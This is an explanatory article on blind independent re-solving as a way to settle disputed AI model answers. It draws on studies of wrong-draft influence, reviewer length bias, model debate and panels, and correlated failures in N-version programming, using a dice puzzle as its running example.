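# Independent re-solving as a way to settle disagreements in AI model reasoning

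## What is an independent re-solve, and what kind of disagreement can it settle?

An independent re-solve is a second solution to a problem, produced from scratch by a solver that has no access to the first. Researchers use it on AI language models, which often reach different answers to the same question through reasoning that can seem convincing in each case. The new solver can be another model, the same model with different instructions, or a computer program that computes the answer exactly. The re-solve is blind if the new solver sees neither the earlier answer nor the earlier reasoning.

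A simple dice puzzle illustrates such a dispute. Someone rolls two dice, and at least one shows a six. What is the chance that both do? Solution A gives 1/12, based on a count of 12 outcomes with a six, while Solution B gives 1/11, based on a count of 11. At most one is right, and we can't tell which from the answers alone.

### Where disagreements come from

A language model writes its output in small pieces of text called tokens. For each position, it computes a probability for every possible token, then picks one partly by chance, a step called sampling. The same model can therefore give different answers to the same question. A setting called temperature controls the amount of chance, and at temperature 0 the model always picks the most probable token. Even then, the answers vary in practice. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a technical post from the AI company Thinking Machines,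 attributes this variation mainly to server load, which changes the number of requests in a batch. Batch size affects the order in which the hardware adds numbers, and rounding makes the sums differ slightly.

Most current models also write out steps, called the reasoning trace or chain of thought, before they answer. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) give an example in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*. Asked about a car park, the model writes that there are three cars already, that two more arrive, and that 3 + 2 = 5 before it gives the answer. In 2022 a user had to prompt for these steps. Current models write them without being asked because developers have trained them to, as Nananukul and Kejriwal (2026) point out in *From Small to Large*.

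Wang and colleagues introduced self-consistency, which samples one model many times on a question and takes the most frequent answer. With 40 samples per question, it raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM-540B from 56.5% to 74.4% on a set of grade-school arithmetic problems. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) says it is still among the most widely used techniques of its kind, but *Self-Consistency Is Losing Its Edge* (2025) reports that the gains level off early on newer models.

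The simplest kind of disagreement is between two samples, but a model's answer can also change within a single run. *Not All Test-Time Compute Is Evidence* (Shen and Yao, 2026) recorded the answers two small Qwen3 models had partway through their reasoning, once the model was confident enough, and compared them with the final answers. The two differed on about 17% of questions. For the larger model, the rate ranged from 1% on a set of graduate-level science questions to 35% on questions that require chaining several facts together. The later answer is sometimes worse. On one competition problem, the model had the correct minimum value, 6, midway, then changed it to 7 based on a faulty symmetry argument.

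Different models often disagree too. In *PHYRD*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave five models 63 derivations from theoretical physics. Ten were completed by all five models and six by none. On the other 47, at least one model produced a full solution and at least one did not.

Something similar happens between versions of one model. During training, developers save copies of the model's parameters, called checkpoints. Li, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Sampling for Forgotten Reasoning in LLMs*, followed a small model through training and found that at least one intermediate checkpoint had solved 76.7% of the problems in a competition mathematics set, counting each problem separately, while the final model got only 30% right. Part of that gap is probably luck, since a problem counted as solved if any one checkpoint got it right once. Still, the final model clearly fails on some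 problems that an earlier checkpoint solved.

The remaining case is a disagreement between a model and an answer key, the list of official answers to a test. Either can be wrong, even when many models agree against the key. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (Berriche, Shalby and colleagues, 2026) looked at cybersecurity questions on which a majority of models rejected the official answer. An automated checker that could search for sources examined 998 of them and found the key wrong in 238 cases and right in 653. The proportions were quite different in medicine, where Nananukul and Kejriwal examined 107 exam questions that all twelve of their models had missed. Their auditor was a model that answered each question before it saw the others' answers. Doubts about the key remained after a second look in 65 cases, but the auditor classed only 18 of those keys as wrong. It attributed 24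 cases to ambiguous questions and most of the rest to a defensible alternative answer. A unanimous vote against the key is therefore a reason to look again, and not much more. *Truncated Reasoning Under a Budget* (2026) reaches the same conclusion about seven runs that all agree on a non-key answer, since the models may share a gap in knowledge or misread the question in the same way.

Zhang and colleagues run blind solvers on their own physics problems before release. When a solver's result does not match the reference solution, they allow for three explanations: the solver made a mistake, the wording is ambiguous, or the reference is defective. A re-solve works best on disagreements caused by mistakes, whether in a model's answer or in the reference. It cannot settle an ambiguity, because two careful solvers may read the question differently and continue to disagree. In that case, the re-solve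 is useful for showing that the question needs to be rewritten. The method also requires a question with a definite answer that follows from the material supplied, so it helps little with a disagreement over which of two essays is more elegant.

### Four responses to a disputed answer

Someone faced with the answers 1/12 and 1/11 could sample the model again, have a model review the existing traces, let the solvers discuss the problem, or ask for a blind re-solve. These options differ mainly in what the solver can see.

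| Response | Who does the work | Sees the earlier answer? | Sees the earlier reasoning? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sample again | The same model, same prompt | No | No |
| Review the trace | The same model or another | Yes | Usually |
| Discuss | The solvers in dispute | Yes, after a first round alone | Yes, after a first round alone |
| Re-solve blind | A solver that differs in prompt, checkpoint, model or route | No | No |

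A fresh sample, like any other blind re-solve, is produced without seeing the earlier answer. But the solver is the same, so a model inclined to count 12 outcomes may well count 12 again. In *Verification Mirage*, Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested this on questions about medical images. They took answers they knew were wrong and had the same model solve the questions again without seeing those answers. In 79.0% of cases, it made the same error or a compatible one.

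Review means checking an existing answer while looking at it. *Think Again or Think Longer?* (Dip, Zhou and Zhang, 2026) describes a version called active verification, in which a model receives its earlier attempt and must run at least two checks on it, such as substituting the answer back into the problem or testing units and bounds. The model may change the answer only if a check fails.

How much a reviewer sees varies widely. In *MathDuels* (2026), a benchmark in which models write problems for each other, the reviewer receives the problem, the official answer from the model that wrote it, and every distinct rival answer with its trace. The answer the reviewer selects becomes the official one. In *Solver Agent* (2026), a system for theoretical physics, the verifier receives a single recorded claim and the entries it depends on. It is told to derive the claim again by another route where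 feasible.

Some designs are borderline cases. *Decentralized LLM Workflows via Sequential Auctions* (2026) includes a prompt named "Blind Re-Derive", which hides the derivation but shows the claimed final answer. The solver works out the problem in a scratchpad and then reports whether its result matches. This is at most half-blind, because the prompt gives the solver the answer it is expected to reach, such as "1/12", before it starts.

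In a discussion, models usually answer independently at first and then see each other's answers. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), two models first answer alone. Over the next five turns, each reads the other's position, identifies where they disagree, acknowledges the stronger argument and revises its own position. A judge then rules on the final positions.

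In a full blind re-solve, the new solver sees none of the earlier answers or reasoning. When their base model's midway and final answers differed, Shen and Yao gave three other models only the question and its answer options, and none of the three saw what the others wrote. With the smaller base model, average accuracy over seven benchmarks rose from 70.8% for the model's own final answers to 73.8%. Letting four models read one another's answers and revise before a vote gave 72.6%, and having the base model judge all the answers gave 71.5%. The gain over the base model alone comes partly from using larger models. Comparing the blind re-solve with the discussion and the judge is fairer because all three methods drew on the same pool of models, and it shows a small advantage for blindness.

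### The procedure in outline

Researchers vary the details, but a complete re-solve goes through roughly these steps.

1. Freeze the first solution, or both solutions if two are already in dispute. The answer and the trace stay exactly as they are from here on. Without a fixed starting point nobody can tell afterwards whether the extra work repaired anything.

2. Pass on only the original problem. That means the full wording, with any answer options, images or documents that belong to it, and no commentary. Even a helpful remark like "take care when counting the outcomes" gives away where the trouble lies. The reason for such strictness is that wrong drafts in view pull new reasoning toward similar errors, an effect that *Contextual Drag* (2026) documents.

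3. Change something about the solver. The mildest change is a new prompt, for instance one that asks for a list of all the dice outcomes where the first solution argued in general terms. A different checkpoint or a different model goes further, and several models together form a mixed panel. One can also change the route, meaning the method by which the solution comes about. On a symbolic route, someone (often a model) translates the problem into a formal language, and a machine then computes or checks the result exactly. For the dice this could be a few lines of code that run through all 36 rolls. The translation is called the encoding, and it can contain mistakes of its own.

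4. Extract the intermediate claims from the old and new solutions. An intermediate claim is a statement or value that a solution establishes on the way to its answer and that someone could check separately. "There are 12 outcomes with a six" is one.

5. Compare the claims. *Divergent-Convergent Reasoning* (2026) gives its model a prompt for this, which sorts the steps of several solutions into "consensus steps", common to all of them, and "divergent steps", where they part. In that system the model reads every proposal before it writes its own solution, so the result is not blind, but the same sorting works on solutions that came about separately. A step on which two solutions give incompatible results is a contested claim; for the dice it is the number of outcomes with a six. Sometimes the contested claim can have a blind test to itself. Jin and colleagues reduce a dispute between two readings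 of a medical image to one neutral question about what is visible. A fresh run of the model answers that question without knowing either reading, and only then does the procedure match the observation to the two answers.

6. Compare the final answers, once they are in the same form. 1/11 and "one in eleven" have to count as one answer. Shen and Yao convert every answer to a standard form, such as an option letter, before they count votes.

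7. Decide whether to confirm the first answer, replace it or leave the matter open. The rule that turns re-solves into a decision is called arbitration. Shen and Yao use a simple one. If at least two of the three outside solvers agree on an answer that the base model held neither midway nor at the end, that answer wins. Otherwise the decision goes to whichever of the base model's two answers has more support.

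The last step can correct an answer or spoil it, and a single accuracy figure doesn't show how often each happens. Dip and colleagues therefore separately count helpful fixes, which turn a wrong answer into a right one, and harmful flips, which do the reverse. When they applied active verification to every item in a set of common-sense questions, harmful flips occurred on 5.9% of the questions and accuracy fell from 76.5% to 72.3%. They were testing review, but the same two counts can be made for a blind re-solve. If solution B's 1/11 replaces solution A's 1/12, whether the change is a fix or a flip depends on a count of outcomes that nobody has yet checked.

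## Why should the new solver not see the earlier reasoning?

Suppose someone gives Solution A from the dice puzzle to a new solver and asks it to count the outcomes again. If the new solver also gets 12, it may have counted for itself or followed the draft. The answer alone isn't enough to tell which, so their agreement is weak evidence. Many models also solve fewer problems when they see a wrong draft than when they see no draft.

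### The effect of a wrong draft

*Contextual Drag*, a February 2026 paper from researchers at Princeton University, measures this harm. The researchers tested 11 models on 8 tasks: four mathematics competitions, two sets of multiple-choice questions, a test about the behaviour of short programs, and the number puzzle Game of 24. They tested closed models such as GPT-5 only on the competitions because of the expense.

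Each model attempted the problems without a draft and also with one or two wrong drafts in the prompt. The drafts were real failed attempts by the three best open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download) on each task. When the prompt included drafts, the researchers told the model to check each one step by step, say whether it was correct, and then give a correct solution. They kept only problems of medium difficulty, which the draft writers had solved at least twice and failed at least twice.

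A single wrong draft typically cost 10 to 20 percentage points. These are the results for six of the models on ten problems from the 2024 AIME, an American competition for high-school students, with 16 attempts per problem:

| Model | No draft | One wrong draft | Two wrong drafts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 98.8% | 98.8% | 95.0% |
| GPT-5 | 88.8% | 88.1% | 86.3% |
| Nemotron-32B | 83.8% | 67.5% | 63.1% |
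| GPT-OSS-120B | 66.3% | 43.8% | 43.8% |
| Qwen3-32B | 65.0% | 41.3% | 30.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 51.9% | 17.5% | 21.3% |

GPT-OSS-20B, a small open-weight model from OpenAI, had the largest fall in accuracy with one draft, from 51.9% to 17.5%. When it could see the draft, five attempts produced at least one right answer only 40.0% of the time, still below the 51.9% it reached in a single attempt without the draft.

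However, the prompt with the draft also told the model to verify it. When the researchers kept the draft but removed that instruction, GPT-OSS-20B scored 41.25%, recovering about 24 of the 34 lost points. The remaining loss of about ten points is in line with the typical figure. GPT-OSS-120B also did better on this set without the instruction, while removing it made little difference for the Nemotron and Qwen models.

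Gemini 3 Pro was barely affected, losing at most about four points on any of the four competitions. GPT-5 lost about six points on two of them with one draft and almost nothing on the other two. These drops may be small partly because the researchers chose problems that were hard for open-weight models but may have been easier for these two, and a wrong draft probably has less influence on an easy problem. But GPT-5 also lost little on a set where it scored only 77% without a draft, so difficulty can't be the whole explanation. The stronger models may also be better at ignoring a bad draft.

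The effect matters most for systems that repeatedly show a model its last attempt and ask for a better one. GPT-OSS-20B got steadily worse when used this way. When the researchers used self-consistency instead, accuracy rose as they added samples.

### Why a warning is not enough

Researchers can use the Game of 24 to see what a model takes from a draft. The player must combine four whole numbers from 1 to 13, using each once, to make 24. Given 2, 4, 6 and 8, the attempt 8 × 6 ÷ (4 + 2) fails because it equals 8. We can draw any such expression as a tree, with the numbers at the tips and the operations at the forks. The tree edit distance between two expressions is the smallest number of changes (adding, deleting or relabelling a node) that turns one tree into the other. The correct solution 8 × 6 ÷ (4 − 2) is at distance 1 from the failed attempt, because the only change is from plus to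 minus. Another correct solution, 6 × 2 + 8 + 4, is much further away.

The Princeton researchers found that models' solutions were consistently closer to the wrong draft when the models had read it. This shows that the models were reusing the structure of an attempt that had failed. The distance from the draft does not measure error, because a solution can be close to a failed attempt and still be right, as the example shows. On this puzzle, one wrong draft cut the accuracy of Qwen3-32B from 78.5% to 43.4%.

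Telling the model that the draft is wrong helps some models a great deal but not others. In one version of the experiment, the prompt stated several times that the draft's final answer was incorrect and must not be copied. On the AIME 2024 problems, Nemotron-32B reached 76.9% with this warning, against 67.5% with an unlabelled draft and 83.8% with no draft. The warning did not help GPT-OSS-20B, which stayed at 17.5%, and GPT-OSS-120B scored even lower than with an unlabelled draft, at 25.0%. The prompt still asked for a step-by-step check, which seems to hurt these two models whether or not the draft is labelled. On four-option general-knowledge questions, five of six models did better with a wrong draft that was labelled as wrong than with no draft, perhaps because the label rules out one option.

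From a label of this kind, the model learns only that the final answer is wrong, not which step is faulty. The whole draft is still in the prompt, where it influences every token the model writes. A model can therefore reject the answer and still set up the problem in the same way. The researchers suggest that the architecture may favour such reuse, though they did not test this. In runs where GPT-OSS-20B correctly judged the draft to be wrong without any label, it still solved only 28.5% of the AIME 2024 problems. The Nemotron models did better in such runs than with no draft, but selecting for a correct verdict favours runs that were already going well.

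They also trained GPT-OSS-20B to start over whenever it found an error in a draft. Training raised the model's accuracy when it was shown a wrong draft from 17.5% to 40.6% on the 2024 AIME problems, but only from 18.8% to 20.7% on the 2025 problems. It also made the model worse at using correct drafts.

All these models date from 2025 or earlier. Li, Shi and Li (2026), in *When Reasoning Traces Conflict with Evidence*, studied a related problem in models including Gemma 4 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, both from 2026. They changed one fact in a source passage, such as the birthplace of the comedian Jimmy Fallon. A model reasoned from one version of the passage, then was given the other version and asked for a final answer, with its old reasoning still present. When a small Gemma 4 model continued from its old reasoning, its answer matched the current passage in 13.6% of these conflicts. The figure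 rose to 74.2% when the old reasoning came in a new request, ahead of the passage. They tested DeepSeek-V4-Pro only with a new request, and its answer matched the current passage in 58.4% of conflicts. Old reasoning evidently still affects newer models, at least when they answer without thinking again.

The same experiment gives the best argument against insisting that the new solver see none of the earlier reasoning. Telling Qwen3-14B to check the old reasoning against the passage did not help. Its answers matched the passage in 12.9% of conflicts, compared with 14.1% without the instruction. When the model reasoned from the beginning, with the old trace shown as notes that might be outdated or wrong, the figure was 86.6%. Reasoning from the same passages with no old trace gave 90.2% accuracy. Most of the improvement therefore came from solving the question again, and hiding the trace could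 have added only about four points. However, these questions could be answered from a short passage, and a subtle error in a long derivation is probably harder to disregard.

### Judging the traces instead

A dispute can also be settled by showing a model both solutions and having it choose. Shen and Yao tried this on questions where Qwen3-8B's midway and final answers differed. They removed any sign of which answer came later and balanced the order in which the two appeared. The model chose its final answer in 97.7% of disputes on MuSR, a set of story puzzles such as murder mysteries, and in 95.1% on MMLU-Pro, a difficult test of general knowledge.

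The model favored the later answer more than its accuracy justified. The published percentages imply that, in the MuSR disputes where exactly one answer was right, the later one was right slightly less than half the time. Yet when only the earlier answer was right, the model never chose it on MuSR and chose it in 6.7% of cases on MMLU-Pro.

Outside reviewers had almost the same bias, so a model's preference for its own work does not seem to explain it. When three models from other developers read the full traces and voted, they chose the later answer in 93.0% of the MuSR disputes and 91.8% of the MMLU-Pro disputes.

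The later answer comes with a longer trace, so Shen and Yao next had Qwen3-8B summarise both traces at about the same length. The reviewers' preference for the later answer dropped to 69.8% and 61.7%. On MuSR they now recognised a correct earlier answer in 33.3% of cases, up from 5.6%, but they also became worse at recognising a correct later answer. Their overall accuracy rose only from 47.1% to 50.0% on MuSR, which is chance level, and fell from 73.2% to 65.0% on MMLU-Pro. Length explains much of the bias, but even with equal-length summaries the reviewers could not reliably tell which argument was sound. There were few disputes (roughly 34 on MuSR and 41 on MMLU-Pro, judging by the percentages), so a difference of a few points means little.

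Hiding the traces avoids this bias, but it can't remove the solver's initial leaning. Shen and Yao also asked models to answer questions immediately, without reasoning, and then to solve them again with full reasoning. When Qwen3-8B's first answer was wrong, it ended with the same wrong answer in 61.9% of cases on MuSR and 26.2% on MMLU-Pro. An 80-billion-parameter Qwen model was no better overall, at 58.7% and 32.4%. Some of these repeats are due to chance, especially on MuSR, where questions have few options. The rest suggest that a model re-solving its own question may well repeat its mistake even when its earlier reasoning is hidden.

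There is some evidence that hiding the history also helps when a model only reviews finished work. In *Cross-Context Review*, Song (2026) had Claude Opus 4.6 produce 30 pieces of work (Python functions, technical documents and presentation scripts) and planted five errors in each. The same model then looked for the errors under four conditions. Song scored each review by F1, which combines the share of planted errors that the reviewer found with the share of its complaints that were correct.

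| What the reviewer sees | F1 |
|---|---|
| Only the finished work, in a fresh session | 28.6% |
| The full history of the session that produced it | 24.6% |
| The finished work and the original request, in a fresh session | 23.8% |
| The full history and a first review | 21.7% |

Reviewing the work twice in the same session was no better than reviewing it once, so repetition doesn't explain why a fresh session did better. Song suggests several possible reasons, including a shorter prompt and the reviewer not knowing that the work is its own. Reviewers in fresh sessions also wrote in English, while those in the original session wrote in Korean. Language could explain part of the difference but not all of it, since the reviewer given the original request also wrote in English and scored only 23.8%. Even in the best condition, reviewers found an average of only 1.4 of the five errors.

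This experiment tests review, not re-solving. The reviewer still reads the finished work but doesn't see how it was produced. The poor result with the original request doesn't apply to re-solving either, because a re-solver needs to know the problem.

### When it helps to see other solutions

Hiding earlier drafts from the solver also has a drawback, because some drafts are right. In *Contextual Drag*, correct drafts generally led to large gains. Suppose a solver working alone gets 70% of questions right and, if it sees a draft, adopts the draft's answer one time in five. With drafts that are right 90% of the time, its accuracy becomes 0.8 × 70% + 0.2 × 90% = 74%. With drafts that are right 40% of the time, it falls to 64%. Under these assumptions, showing the drafts helps exactly when they are more accurate than the solver. It is less likely to help with disputed answers, since a dispute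 is a sign that the draft may be wrong.

Real solvers do not adopt drafts at random, and they may recognise a good argument that they would not have found alone. This is the main hope behind letting models exchange solutions. Two experiments from 2026 compare this with blind solving.

In Shen and Yao's experiment, blind solving scored higher than the exchange with both base models. With the larger model it led by about one point, but nearly all of that lead came from MuSiQue, a benchmark that requires chaining several facts together, where the blind panel scored 68.7% and the exchange 62.7%. The average lead over the other six benchmarks was only about a tenth of a point. Besides what the models could see, the methods also differed in how they were applied. The exchange used four models on every question, while the blind panel worked only on questions where the base model's midway and final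 answers differed.

In *Reasoning Consensus*, Parulekar, Lee and colleagues (2026) found a small advantage in letting models see each other's work. They used four small models from different developers and allowed every method 12 generations per question. In Mixture-of-Agents, the models work in three layers, and each layer after the first reads the previous layer's output. In ReConcile, the models discuss the question over three rounds. In the researchers' own method, the models solve the question without seeing each other's work, and the answers are then weighed by the reasoning steps their solutions share.

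| Experiment | Method | Do solvers see each other's work? | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shen and Yao, larger base model | Blind panel | No | 74.9% |
| | Exchange, then vote | Yes | 74.0% |
| | Judge reads all answers | No, but the judge does | 72.9% |
| Parulekar and colleagues | Majority vote | No | 69.0% |
| | Reasoning Consensus | No | 69.4% |
| | ReConcile | Yes | 69.5% |
| | Mixture-of-Agents | Yes | 70.3% |

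Mixture-of-Agents leads Reasoning Consensus 70.3% to 69.4%, but its results varied between runs with a standard deviation of 1.7 points, so the order could easily change. The results on individual benchmarks are more informative. Mixture-of-Agents beat the blind majority vote 73.3% to 67.7% on medical questions, 63.1% to 57.2% on graduate-level science and 72.1% to 66.7% on murder mysteries. It lost 47.1% to 52.0% on puzzles about where a character would look for an object.

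One possible explanation is that exchange spreads knowledge. If only one of four models knows a medical fact, the other three will outvote it when they answer blind, but in an exchange they can read the fact and perhaps recognise that it settles the question. Exchange also spreads mistakes, which Parulekar and colleagues suggest happened on the object puzzles. The make-up of the panels may matter too, since Shen and Yao's blind panel included models much larger than the base model and so may have had less to gain from sharing. Their results on graduate-level science fit this explanation, with exchange and blind solving scoring within about half a point of each other. But neither experiment changed only whether models could see other solutions, so this remains a guess. Earlier studies cited by Shen and Yao found that most of the benefit of debate between models comes from the majority vote,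 not the exchange.

The form of the exchange also matters. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, a judge model rules on disputes between two other models, at least one of which starts with the right answer. When each model had to defend its original answer, as in a standard debate, the judge was right 49.2% of the time, about as often as a coin toss. When the models could concede points and change their minds, the judge was right 62.1% of the time. Both conditions involved an exchange, so the result can't be used to compare either one with a blind re-solve.

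Letting solvers discuss their reasoning seems reasonable for someone who wants the most accurate answer to a medical question, but any agreement they reach afterward is no longer independent. Someone who wants both accuracy and independence can record each solver's first answer before it sees any other reasoning, then let the solvers discuss the question.

### Passing on only part of the earlier work

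One option between a bare problem and a full trace is to pass on only the locations of suspect steps. *Reasoning Jury* (Wang, Singh and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 30 problems from the 2026 AIME. A model produced 64 solutions to each problem, and a panel of other models flagged errors in 877 of the 1,920 traces, though 57.6% of the flagged solutions had the right final answer. The first model then tried again on the flagged solutions. It was right 71.2% of the time when given only the locations of the suspect steps, and 76.2% when also given a description and severity rating for each error. The fuller feedback corrected more wrong answers (181 of 372, against 146) and changed fewer right answers to wrong ones (18 of 505, against 27).

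Both prompts contained the whole earlier solution, because a location such as "step 14" is useless without the trace. There was no blind retry for comparison, so we can't tell whether 71.2% is better or worse than the model would have done with a clean start, or conclude that a solver should be told as much as possible. We could estimate the clean-start rate from existing data, using each problem's success rate over its 64 original solutions, which were fresh attempts. Averaged over the flagged traces, that rate is probably between 57.6% and the model's overall score of 80.0%, so it could be higher or lower than 71.2%.

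A second option is to remove the bad parts of a draft and pass on the rest. In one remedy that *Contextual Drag* tested, the model first writes a plan without seeing the draft. It then uses the plan to pick out the draft's correct and useful steps, and solves the problem using only those steps. For Nemotron-32B, this beat solving with no draft on six of the eight tasks, with the largest gain on problems from a 2025 competition (92.0% versus 80.4%). For GPT-OSS-20B, it was worse than no draft on seven of the eight. The method depends on the model's ability to tell good steps from bad. It also takes three calls, while solving with no draft takes one, so extra computation may account for some of the gains.

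A third option is to hide the steps and show the final answer, as the "Blind Re-Derive" prompt does. Results from Li and colleagues suggest that this hides the less influential part. When two Qwen3 models answered questions from an earlier trace, the last line alone gave accuracy within two points of the whole trace. When the researchers replaced the right answer inside a trace with a wrong name, between 40% and 64% of previously correct answers became wrong, depending on model size. These models answered straight from the trace, and a solver that works through the whole problem would probably be misled less often. Even so, if only one part of Solution A can be hidden from the new solver, it is safer to hide the answer, 1/12.

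## How much is agreement between two solutions worth?

Suppose a new solver works on the dice puzzle without seeing Solution A and also gets 1/12. It can't have copied the answer, so the match is some evidence that 1/12 is correct. But both solvers may have miscounted the outcomes in the same way. The strength of the evidence depends on how often each solver is right, how often both fail on the same question, and how often their wrong answers match.

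### A worked example

Suppose two solvers each answer 70% of questions correctly and, when both are wrong, give the same wrong answer 80% of the time. Assume at first that their failures are independent, meaning that one solver failing on a question doesn't change the chance that the other fails on it.

1. Both solvers are right on 0.7 × 0.7 = 49% of questions.
2. Both are wrong on 0.3 × 0.3 = 9%.
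3. They give the same wrong answer on 0.8 × 9% = 7.2%.
4. They therefore agree on 49% + 7.2% = 56.2% of questions, and the agreed answer is right in 49 / 56.2 = 87% of those cases.

Agreement has raised the chance of a right answer from 70% to 87%.

But real questions vary in difficulty. If half are hard and half are easy, and each solver fails on 50% of the hard ones and 10% of the easy ones, each still fails on 30% overall. Both fail on 0.5 × 0.5 = 25% of the hard questions and 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of the easy ones, or 13% overall. Both are right on 25% of the hard questions and 81% of the easy ones, or 53% overall. They share a wrong answer on 0.8 × 13% = 10.4%, so an agreed answer is right 53 / 63.4 = 84% of the time.

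The solvers could instead have opposite strengths. Suppose one fails on 50% of geometry questions and 10% of algebra questions, the other has these rates reversed, and the test has equal numbers of both. In either subject, both fail on 0.5 × 0.1 = 5% of questions and both succeed on 0.5 × 0.9 = 45%. If 80% of joint failures produce the same wrong answer, they share a wrong answer on 0.8 × 5% = 4% of questions, and an agreed answer is right 45 / (45 + 4) = 92% of the time.

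Finally, one solver may copy the other. The two then agree on every question, including the 30% they get wrong, so an agreed answer is right only 70% of the time.

| How the solvers fail | Both wrong | Both right | They agree | Agreed answer is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opposite strengths | 5% | 45% | 49% | 92% |
| Independently | 9% | 49% | 56.2% | 87% |
| On the same hard questions | 13% | 53% | 63.4% | 84% |
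| One copies the other | 30% | 70% | 100% | 70% |

In this example, the more often the solvers agree, the less their agreement is worth. Someone without an answer key can observe only how often they agree, and a high rate could mean that both solvers are good or that they make the same mistakes.

The 84% also averages over easy and hard questions. On the easy half, an agreed answer is right 81 / 81.8 = 99% of the time. On the hard half, it is right 25 / 45 = 56% of the time, barely better than the 50% each solver gets alone. People most want a second solution for disputed questions, which are probably harder than average, so agreement may be worth least there.

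Agreement is stronger evidence when wrong answers can differ. On a yes-or-no question, two wrong answers always match, so if two independent solvers are each right 70% of the time, an answer they agree on is right 49 / 58 = 84% of the time. If the answer can be any whole number up to 999, two wrong answers may rarely match. If they match 10% of the time, an agreed answer is right 49 / 49.9 = 98% of the time. This advantage can disappear when a tempting mistake leads many solvers to the same wrong number.

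### Why separate work still fails together

Software engineers faced this problem long before language models. In the 1970s, Liming Chen and Algirdas Avizienis proposed N-version programming, in which several teams separately write the same program from one specification. The programs run side by side, and the system uses the majority output. Hardware engineers already used spare components in this way. On the Airbus A310, two separately written programs controlled the slats and flaps. Swedish State Railways used a similar pair around Gothenburg, and the signals turned red if the programs disagreed.

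The hoped-for reliability depended on independent failures. If each of two programs fails once in a thousand runs, independence implies that both fail together once in a million. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, showed why keeping the teams apart does not guarantee this. For every input, they considered the share of all possible programmers whose program would fail on it, which we can call the input's difficulty. If we pick two programmers at random, the chance that both programs fail on an input is its difficulty squared. Averaged over all inputs, this gives:

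chance that both fail = (average difficulty)² + variance of difficulty

The variance is the average squared distance from the mean. In the example with hard and easy questions, the difficulties are 0.5 and 0.1, each 0.2 from their mean of 0.3, so the variance is 0.04. Adding the squared mean, 0.09, gives the 13% from before. A variance is never negative, so programs from one population fail together at least as often as they would if their failures were independent. The two rates are equal only if every input is equally difficult.

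Low failure rates don't remove the problem. Eckhardt and Lee considered a case where about 99% of inputs cause no failures in any program and the average program fails on 2 inputs in 10,000. If failures were independent, a majority vote among five programs would fail less than once in a billion inputs. With the varying difficulty they assumed, reaching that rate takes seventeen programs. They had no data on real programs, so the distribution of difficulty was a guess.

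Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the model to programs written by different methods, where an input can be hard for one method and easy for another. Their version replaces the variance with a covariance, which measures whether the same inputs are hard for both methods and can be negative. For the solvers with opposite strengths, one difficulty is always 0.2 above the mean when the other is 0.2 below, so the covariance is −0.04 and the chance that both fail is 0.09 − 0.04, or 5%. In theory, then, programs written by different methods can do better than programs that fail independently. This is the main argument for changing something about the solver in a re-solve, although we can't tell from the theory which change of prompt, checkpoint or model will help.

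### Testing independence with real programs

The best-known test of the assumption is Knight and Leveson's 1986 paper, *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. In their experiment, 27 students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine each wrote a program that reads simulated radar data and decides whether to launch an interceptor missile. Knight and Leveson told the students not to discuss the task with each other, and accepted a program only after it passed 200 random tests. They then ran all 27 programs on a million more random cases and compared the results with those of a carefully checked reference program.

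Six of the programs never failed, and even the worst failed on just under 1% of cases. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 cases, about ten times the roughly 126 expected if they had failed independently at their individual rates. Eight programs failed together on two of those cases.

Some of the shared mistakes were subtle. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves. The two comparisons are equivalent in exact arithmetic, but they could give different results at the limited precision the task required. More than one student overlooked one of the two ways in which three points can lie on a straight line. This mistake caused 231 failures in one program and 37 in another, and the first program also failed on all 37 of those cases.

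Similar teaching at one university doesn't seem to explain the overlap, since the shared faults in a preliminary analysis all involved programs from both universities. Knight and Leveson suggested that some parts of a problem may be difficult for everyone. They also suggested that testing may catch unusual mistakes and leave the common ones. If so, better testing could make programs more reliable while making their remaining failures more alike.

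The experiment covered one small problem, and most of the students had less than a year of programming experience outside their degrees. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001) reviewed the later work in *Modelling software design diversity* and concluded that separate versions bring some gain, but that engineers can't calculate it by assuming the versions fail independently.

Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment by giving the original specification to coding agents, which are AI systems that write and test software. The agents used models from several developers and wrote in Pascal, Python and Rust. Of 69 combinations of agent system, model and language, 48 produced a program that passed the acceptance tests. On a million random cases, two or more programs failed together 429 times, compared with about 115 expected if the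 programs had failed independently.

Voting still helped, since a single program failed on an average of 387 cases and a majority vote among three failed on 131. But given the individual failure rates, an average trio would have failed less than once if failures had been independent. Ron and colleagues traced many of the shared failures to difficult or ambiguous parts of the specification. Even very different solvers can make the same mistake when they receive the same unclear problem, which is a reason to check a question's wording before adding more solvers.

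### When more votes make the answer worse

A common response to doubt is to collect more answers. Whether this helps depends on a quantity that Shen and Yao call the truth margin. It is the expected share of votes for the right answer minus the share for the most popular wrong one:

truth margin = accuracy − concentration × (1 − accuracy)

Here accuracy is the chance that a vote on this particular question is right, and concentration (short for wrong-answer concentration) is the share of wrong votes that go to the most popular wrong answer. If votes are independent, adding more of them makes the right answer increasingly likely to win when the margin is positive, and the most popular wrong answer more likely to win when it is negative.

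Suppose a model gets a question right in 40% of samples and the concentration is 0.9. The most popular wrong answer then receives 0.9 × 60% = 54% of the votes, and the truth margin is 40% − 54% = −14 points. The most frequent answer among 100 samples is right only about 7% of the time, compared with 40% for a single sample.

With the same 40% accuracy and a concentration of 0.5, the most popular wrong answer gets 0.5 × 60% = 30% of the votes, so the margin is +10 points. If the other wrong votes are spread over many answers, the most frequent answer among 100 samples is right about 88% of the time. The margin falls to zero at a concentration of two-thirds, where the right answer and the most popular wrong answer each get 40%. When accuracy is above 50%, the margin is always positive because the wrong answers together get less than half the votes.

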